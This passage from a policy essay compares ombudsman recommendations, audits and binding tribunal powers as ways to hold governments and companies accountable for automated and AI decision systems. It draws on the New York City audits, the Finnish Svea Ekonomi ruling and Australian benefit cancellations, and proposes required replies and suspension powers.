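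Publicity works best on a government that has to face voters. A lender or an employer may lose little by ignoring a report that its customers never see. Even a government can resist when agreeing would be expensive, and the health department merely "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation on overrides. Recommendations can also lose force over time. In 2026, state auditors followed up on advice they had given New York City in 2023 about its own use of AI. The city had carried out the advice only in part, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), and still relied on its agencies to report which tools they used.

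Binding powers don't guarantee results either. New York's consumer department could seek daily penalties under the hiring law but barely used its powers. The comptroller, who could only make recommendations, exposed the problem and obtained promises to address most of it. Larger fines would not have helped, because the department lacked the will and the skill to investigate.

Finland's arrangement keeps much of the benefit of both. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the ombudsman investigated but a tribunal issued the ban, so the investigator didn't also act as judge, and the company couldn't ignore the finding. Other countries could copy this and also require organisations to publish a reasoned reply to each recommendation within, say, 60 days. If an organisation refuses and people are still being harmed, the ombudsman could ask the tribunal to suspend the system at once. That power would have been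 valuable in Australia, where the unlawful benefit cancellations continued for months after lawyers noticed the problem.
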